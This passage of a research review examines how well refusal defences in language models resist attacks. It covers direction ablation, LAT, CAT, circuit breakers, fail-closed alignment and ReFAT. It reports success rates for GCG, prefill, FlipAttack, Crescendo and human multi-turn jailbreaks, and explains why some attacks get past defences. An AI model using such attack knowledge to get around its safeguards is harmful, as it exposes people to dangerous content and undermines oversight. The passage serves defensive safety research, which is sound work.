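| Fail-closed | 1.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 17.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

LAT left two of the four models heavily dependent on one direction. On Llama-2-7B, the model Abbas and colleagues studied, it strongly protected against ablation, whereas their untargeted version gave little or no protection. So their result doesn't seem to hold for LAT in general, even on the same base model.

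One part of their result does hold up. Gradient search found a more effective direction than averaging did in all four CAT models, which had adversarial training on their embeddings. Averaging did better in three of the four LAT models. Some of the gaps are tiny, but the pattern fits the idea that LAT makes the relevant direction easier to find by averaging.

CAT's resistance to ablation may also come partly from refusing too much. The CAT version of Llama-3-8B answered only 18% of harmless requests that sound risky, compared with 98% for the original and 92% for the fail-closed model. Ablation worked much better against Yu and colleagues' CAT version of the same model, so results for this defence depend heavily on the training run and test.

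### Whether backups stop jailbreak prompts

Across five models and six prompt attacks, fail-closed alignment had the lowest average attack success rate, at 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for LAT, 3.3% for DeepRefusal, 4.5% for CAT and 11.1% for refusal training that included recovering from a harmful opening. Coalson and Hong ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR anew against each defended model, which makes the comparison fairer than if they had reused prompts.

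The difference from LAT was not statistically significant. On Llama-3-8B, prompt attacks succeeded against the LAT model only 2.0% of the time on average, although ablating a single direction succeeded 51.5% of the time. A model can therefore resist these prompts without backups for that direction. Its refusal signal may be too strong for prompts to suppress, or LAT may have taught it to recognise harmful requests more often.

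Backups may still add some protection. On Gemma-2-2B, the fail-closed model, trained with all earlier directions removed, had an attack success rate between 1% and 2%, averaged over four attacks. This was about five times lower than the rate for a comparison model trained with only the newest direction removed, which must therefore have been roughly 6 to 8%. The undefended model's rate was 54.8%. If the comparison model lacked backups, as its Llama-3-8B equivalent did, most of the improvement came without backups, and adding them prevented most of the remaining successful attacks. PAIR also succeeded at most 4.0% of the time against fail-closed alignment on every model, but up to 17.5% of the time against LAT.

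Attacks that prefill the start of the answer are an exception. They still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time against the fail-closed Llama-3-8B, but no more than 5.5% of the time against the fail-closed Gemma and Qwen models. In Llama-3-8B, the backups may all act before the answer starts, which would explain why they do little once an attacker has supplied the opening.

When a model has one dominant refusal direction, an attack can succeed by suppressing it. FlipAttack, which scrambles the wording of a request, succeeded 82% of the time against Gemma-2-9B both before and after the refusal training with harmful openings. In the trained model, the attack reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4%. When Coalson and Hong restored that direction while the model answered, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. Adding a random vector of the same length instead left the rate at 80%.

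The comparison with a random vector shows that not just any disturbance of that size would have stopped the attack. The earlier objection still applies, because adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse anything. Even so, this is one of the better cases for the targeted account, because the attack almost completely suppressed the direction and this model was unusually vulnerable to ablation.

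### Varied refusals and stable rank

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* traces the link between varied refusal openings and weaker ablation to the first word of the refusal. To make word $r$ more likely, training changes the model so that its last-layer activation moves against the gradient

$$\mathbf{g}=-\mathbf{w}_r+\sum_k p_k\mathbf{w}_k,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the output vector for word $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability the model gives that word. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes the activation towards the same vector.

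*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* measures concentration with the stable rank. For a matrix $M$ with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, this is

$$\mathrm{sr}(M)=\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank of a set of vectors is their total squared length divided by the part that the first SVD direction captures. For (4, 1) and (4, −1), it is 34/32 ≈ 1.06, so the vectors almost form a single direction. For (4, 0) and (0, 4), it is 32/16 = 2.

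For a matrix that records only the first word of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the fraction of refusals that start with the most common word. For 80 refusals, it is 1 if they all start with "I" and 8 if they start with eight different words, ten times each. The paper predicts that more varied first words will also make the model's activations less concentrated, though not by the same factor.

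In the main training experiment, OLMo-2 1B learned to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, and each training run stopped once the refusal rate reached 60%. More varied refusal openings weakened ablation and raised the stable rank of the activations. The paper also found this pattern without further training, by selecting harmful prompts whose refusals started in more varied ways.

This is evidence that refusal can become more spread out, but not that the model gains backup mechanisms for refusing. The experiments removed only one direction, and the paper leaves open whether a higher stable rank makes other kinds of jailbreak harder. In the model that Coalson and Hong trained for comparison, refusal was also spread over several directions, but the model almost always complied once they had removed all of them.

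The apparent effect of LAT also depends on the measure. Stable rank is 1 divided by the first component's share of the variance, so the shares reported by Abbas and colleagues give about 2.0 for the original Llama-2-7B, 2.3 after embedding training and 1.9 after LAT. By this measure, LAT hardly changed how concentrated the variance is, because stable rank doesn't reflect how the rest of the variance is divided.

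On Gemma-2-2B, Coalson and Hong got a 46.8% lower attack success rate when the model trained on its own answers than when it trained on a fixed set written largely by Llama-3-8B. The wording of refusals could therefore confound comparisons between defences, because models trained on different refusals might encode refusal differently for that reason alone.

### Newer models

There is little sign that newer models in general have gained working backups for refusal. Young edited the weights of pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families to remove refusal. The newer release kept more refusal in some pairs but not others, and the result varied with the editing method. Only one increase, in OLMo with direction-based methods, was clearly larger than the variation between runs, and even that depended on how large the variation was.

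These releases also differ in size, architecture and training data, so comparing them reveals little about any particular defence. Young summarises a more directly relevant study by Lan and colleagues (2026), which found that adversarial safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model moved refusal to an earlier layer without increasing its number of dimensions.

### The missing measurement

These studies all examine refusal itself rather than its overlap with unrelated features. No study appears to have measured superposition or feature overlap in a language model before and after ReFAT, circuit breakers or LAT. Adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models, and Elimadi describes testing this in real models with sparse autoencoders as the natural next step.

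Counting features wouldn't be enough. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained toy models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, and suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others. A more relevant quantity is the total squared overlap between the refusal direction and the features unrelated to refusal:

$$O=\sum_i(\hat{\mathbf r}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf v_i)^2.$$

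For 65,536 random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions, $O$ would be about 65,536/4,096 = 16. If a defence works by reducing interference with refusal, it should lower $O$ more than ordinary refusal training on the same data does.

Finding the feature directions is difficult. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model may fit the defended model poorly, especially after circuit breakers, which can greatly increase the norm of activations on harmful text. If each model has its own autoencoder, a change in $O$ could come from the autoencoder rather than the defence.

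Researchers could run a rougher test without an autoencoder by appending many unrelated strings to the same harmful requests and measuring how much the projection onto the refusal direction varies. They would then divide the average gap in projection between harmful and harmless requests by the standard deviation across strings. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the gap is 7 − 2 = 5, so a standard deviation of 1 gives a ratio of 5. A defence that doubled both numbers would strengthen the refusal signal without protecting it any better against interference. If only the gap doubled, unrelated text would have to shift the projection twice as far, relative to its usual variation, to make a harmful request look harmless.

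## What the jailbreaks that still succeed have in common

The attacks that still work against a hardened model show what its training missed. Such an attack may suppress a refusal signal that the defence left exposed, exploit interference between features, or use an input that lies outside what safety training taught the model to treat as harmful (a generalisation gap).

### What each explanation predicts

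In all three cases, activation along the refusal direction can be low when the model starts to answer. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to know how high that activation is for the same kind of request without the attack.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful requests have an average projection of 7 and harmless ones 2. Suppose the model answers a harmful request in Italian when an attack string is added, and the projection is 2.5. If the same request projects to 7 without the string, the string has lowered the projection. If it projects to only 3 without the string, the projection was already low because the model never learned to refuse such requests in Italian.

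| Explanation | Refusal signal for a plain request of the same kind | How the attack changes it | What should stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete suppression | High | A few features make large changes | Reversing those few changes |
| Interference | High | Many unrelated features each make a small change | Reversing the many small changes |
| Generalisation gap | Low | Hardly at all | Training on more inputs of that kind |

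Jailbreaks that exploit interference should also produce unusual activations. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), ordinary inputs activate few features at once, which keeps interference small. To exploit interference, an attacker has to activate features in combinations that natural data never produces. A jailbreak that exploits a generalisation gap could produce activations just like those of an ordinary harmless conversation.

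### Conversations that get past circuit breakers

Crescendo, the multi-turn attack that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, starts with harmless-looking questions and builds on the model's replies. To automate it, they had one language model write the messages and another score the answers. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful objectives, with up to ten turns per attempt and up to ten chances to take back a message and try another.

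The attempts succeeded 54.2% of the time against the rerouted Llama-3-8B and 64.2% of the time against the original model. The 10-point gap is a little under twice its standard error, so circuit breakers may have helped only slightly.

Most of the published success rates are not multiples of 5%, as they should be with 20 attempts per objective. The rates for the rerouted model fit 83 successes in 153 attempts, so the count apparently leaves some attempts out. If the 47 missing attempts all failed, the true rate would be 41.5%, still far above the 3.8% that Zou and colleagues reported for single-turn attacks.

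The protection also varied a lot by objective. The jailbreak success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for a Molotov cocktail manual, but barely changed for a methamphetamine recipe, from 23.5% to 23.1%, and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for converting a firearm to automatic fire. Each rate is based on fewer than 20 attempts, so the smaller differences mean little.

People writing jailbreaks by hand have had similar success. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat window, on 240 HarmBench behaviours. Up to three red teamers attempted each behaviour, with 30 minutes each. An attack counted as successful only if a reviewer and then GPT-4o classified the answer as harmful.

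Three of the defences were open: circuit breakers, LAT and DeRTa, which trains a model to switch to a refusal at any point in a harmful answer. Against these, the red teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated single-turn attacks combined. They also broke Cygnet on 70.4% of behaviours, although Zou and colleagues, who had hardened this closed model through its activations, had reported no successful attacks on it. Cygnet was more robust than the plain circuit-breaker model against automated attacks but less robust against people, so the automated tests also ranked the two models in the wrong order.

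These results suggest that the defences fail for related reasons. The three open defences intervene at different points, yet people got past all of them. All three were trained mainly on short exchanges. Li and colleagues propose this as a reason for the failures, though they didn't train a defence on longer conversations to check.

In Li and colleagues' tests, 91.6% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. The number of turns may not explain their success, because nobody asked the red teamers to try with a single message, and some of the attacks might have worked that way.

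Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this more directly by putting each of five successful Crescendo conversations into a single user message, including the model's earlier replies. Four of the five still worked, and their probes classed nearly the same share of the final answer's tokens as harmful. The accumulated context therefore seems to matter more than the turns. (This is not a practical single-turn attack, because the attacker first needs the replies.)

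### A much lower success rate in 2026

In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five automated multi-turn attacks on the same two models and got quite different results. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Attack | Original Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 61.0 | 18.9 |
| Chain of Attack | 59.5 | 23.4 |
| ActorBreaker | 23.9 | 14.9 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 32.9 | 15.0 |
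| X-Teaming | 50.6 | 12.9 |
| Average | 45.6 | 17.0 |

The two studies found similar success rates for Crescendo on the original model (61.0% and 64.2%) but very different ones on the defended model (18.9% and 54.2%). So the gap on the defended model can't come simply from one test being easier than the other.

A judge that is equally lenient with both models doesn't explain the gap either. Suppose the true rates are 61.0% for the original model and 18.9% for the defended one. To turn 18.9% into 54.2%, the judge would have to count about 44% of the failures as successes. The same error would raise the original model's rate to about 78%, but Bullwinkel and colleagues measured 64.2%, so whatever explains the gap has to affect the defended model more.

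The choice of objectives could explain the difference between the two studies' results. Gong and colleagues used 159 HarmBench behaviours, while Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote ten objectives of their own. Circuit breakers cut the jailbreak success rate on the Molotov objective by almost nine tenths but had no effect on several others, so a test with more objectives like the Molotov one would produce a much lower average success rate.

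The judges could also score the defended model's answers differently. Gong and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the judge gives an answer the highest harmfulness score. A judge that requires a complete answer would reject many of the answers that rerouted models start and then garble, but one that checks a list of criteria might accept some of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automatic scorer's results didn't always match their definition of success, so they produced by hand the five conversations they studied closely.

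A third possibility is that the defence disrupts the attacker's search. In Gong and colleagues' version of the attacks, the attacker keeps rewriting a message until the judge scores the reply higher than any earlier one, or until it runs out of attempts. Garbled replies should score low, so an attacker could stall on an approach that a person would have kept pursuing.

Their own defence, D-Judge, shows how much the search depends on this feedback. It rewrites each of the model's replies so that the meaning stays the same but the attacker's judge misreads how harmful the reply is. On the original Llama-3-8B, this reduced average success from 45.6% to 10.7% without changing the model. An automated attacker can therefore have a low success rate because it failed to find harmful conversations that exist. A patient person might succeed more often than the 17.0% figure suggests, but less often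 than the 54.2% figure if the scorer accepted weak answers.

Running both attackers on the same objectives and scoring every answer with both judges would show which of these differences matters most. Until then, it is safest to conclude that circuit breakers reduce the success of multi-turn attacks by an uncertain amount, and that many of these attacks still succeed.

Even without an added defence, newer models can also be much harder to attack in this way. Gong and colleagues report that X-Teaming succeeded 73.0% of the time against GPT-4o but 11.0% against GPT-5.4. Broader safety training could explain the drop, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell.

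### Does the model recognise the harm?

If a conversation succeeds as a jailbreak because of a generalisation gap, the model might never treat it as harmful. Results from Bullwinkel and colleagues seem to support this, since their probes classed fewer of a harmful answer's tokens as harmful when more of the conversation came before it.

However, these probes were trained on examples from the two datasets that Zou and colleagues had used to train the defence, and on the rerouted model they read layer 20, where the rerouting loss applies. A probe trained this way can score almost perfectly just by detecting whether rerouting has started. When it classes a token as harmless, we learn that the defence did not respond, but not that the model represents the answer as harmless.

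The last layer of the original Llama-3, which has no rerouting, showed the same trend, so part of the effect must come from how the model represents the conversation. In another test, the researchers hid the model's earlier replies from the final answer. The probes then rated the answer as more harmful in some conversations and about the same in others, so the model's own words sometimes help make the context seem harmless. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness.

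The probes' 99.9% accuracy on single-turn data from the rerouted model is also slightly inflated. The researchers describe splitting the data randomly by token, so tokens from the same answer could appear in both the training and test data.

Husieva and Alvarez conclude instead that multi-turn attacks do not work by hiding harm. Harmful conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones as they went on. Telling them apart was generally harder when the models saw only the attacker's latest message, so the models were using information from earlier turns.

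They also computed a direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones, as a rough stand-in for refusal. It was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness directions, so a model could represent the harm in a conversation and still not refuse.

One study applies a probe trained on single messages to the model's answer, while the other applies a direction computed from conversations to the attacker's message. Both results could be right if the model represents harm in conversations in a form that single-turn training did not connect to refusal. This would still be a generalisation gap, but it would lie between recognising harm and refusing.

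Husieva and Alvarez mention a simpler explanation for the trend they found, which is that later messages in an attack may just be more explicit. Their analysis is also correlational, and a direction can separate two groups of conversations without the model using it. They didn't test any hardened models.

The targeted account could also explain why a model recognises harm but does not refuse, if the earlier turns suppress refusal. One way to test this is to keep those turns and replace the last message with a plain statement of the harmful request. If the model refuses, the earlier turns have not disabled refusal, and the attack worked because the original last message did not trigger refusal. If the model complies, the earlier turns probably suppress refusal.

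Interference is the least plausible of the three explanations here. An attack that depends on a precise combination of small overlaps should usually fail when its wording changes. Gong and colleagues tested a defence that paraphrases each message before GPT-4o reads it, and the average success rate across the five attacks fell only from 58.3% to 54.6%. With random changes to the text instead of paraphrasing, it fell to 55.2%. This evidence is indirect, because the attacker could adapt to the paraphrasing and GPT-4o isn't one of the hardened models, but it suggests that the meaning of these conversations matters more than their exact tokens.

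The successful human attacks included more than fluent, harmless-looking conversations. Li and colleagues asked the red teamers to label their main tactic. Gradual escalation, obfuscation (burying the request among harmless text or symbols) and direct requests all worked against all four defences. Obfuscation resembles CodeAttack, which looked harmless along both of HARC's directions and still succeeded 29% of the time against that defence. A gap in coverage is the natural explanation for obfuscation and CodeAttack, but it explains the direct requests less well because safety training covers exactly that kind of input.

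### The strings that still break ReFAT

After ReFAT, GCG still succeeded 13.3% of the time on Llama-3-8B. Yu and colleagues point out that these successful attacks contain other languages and slang, which are very different from the instructions used to compute the refusal direction. They suggest using more varied instructions, which would address a generalisation gap.

The researchers print only two examples, one with an answer in Italian and one in slang, and don't say how common either kind is. They also don't analyse the successful PAIR prompts, although PAIR succeeded almost as often (11.5%). According to the heading above the two answers, they were produced with the refusal direction ablated, but according to the caption, they came from GCG attacks on the trained model. This is probably a labelling error, but if the researchers did ablate the direction as well, the examples would reveal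 less about GCG.

Even if most of the strings that still succeed change the language, that may not be why they work. GCG's search might often produce such strings, including ones that fail. Comparing how often successful and failed strings change the language would show whether the change matters. If 60% of successful strings and 55% of failed ones do, the change explains very little.

A more direct test is to give the trained model the same harmful requests in plain Italian or slang, without the optimised string. If it complies about as often as it does with the string, the change of language is enough to explain the jailbreak, without supposing any interference. If it refuses, the string must have some effect beyond changing the language.

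That could still be either suppression or interference. These strings are not entirely meaningless, since one of them contains a readable word for the language of the answer. That string may work partly through a few strong features for language and partly through many weak ones. Measuring how much each feature contributes to the fall in the refusal signal would distinguish suppression from interference, but no such measurement appears to have been published for jailbreak strings, on defended or undefended models.

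### Why a surviving attack is not evidence of interference

If some attacks still succeed against a defence that protects the refusal direction, their success does not prove that they exploit interference. The defence may not have blocked suppression completely, or the attacks may exploit a generalisation gap.

After ReFAT training, ablating the refusal direction still succeeded 10.4% of the time, so the model was not fully protected even against the ablation used in its training. Some surviving text attacks could work through the same weakness, while others could suppress refusal directions that the training never ablated.

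There is evidence about how one surviving attack, FlipAttack, works. In Coalson and Hong's tests on the refusal-trained Gemma-2-9B, it almost completely suppressed the refusal signal, and restoring that signal stopped the attack. This favours suppression over a generalisation gap as the explanation, since the plain requests produced a strong refusal signal. The tests don't show whether a few features or hundreds lowered the signal.

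The interference explanation needs positive evidence of the same kind, and toy models show what it could look like. Gorton and Lewis varied how much the features overlapped and found that vulnerability changed with it. Researchers could penalise overlap between features in a language model, as Miller and colleagues did in Gemma 2 2B. Their paper leaves open whether this would make a model harder to attack.

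Researchers could answer this by giving two copies of a model the same safety training, one with the overlap penalty and one without, and attacking both with GCG and Crescendo. If both copies refuse plain harmful requests equally often, then on the interference account GCG should succeed less against the copy with less overlap, while Crescendo, which seems to depend on meaning, should do about as well against both. If the two attacks weaken by the same amount, the penalty has probably made the model more cautious in general. If neither weakens, GCG probably didn't work through interference between the features that the penalty separated.
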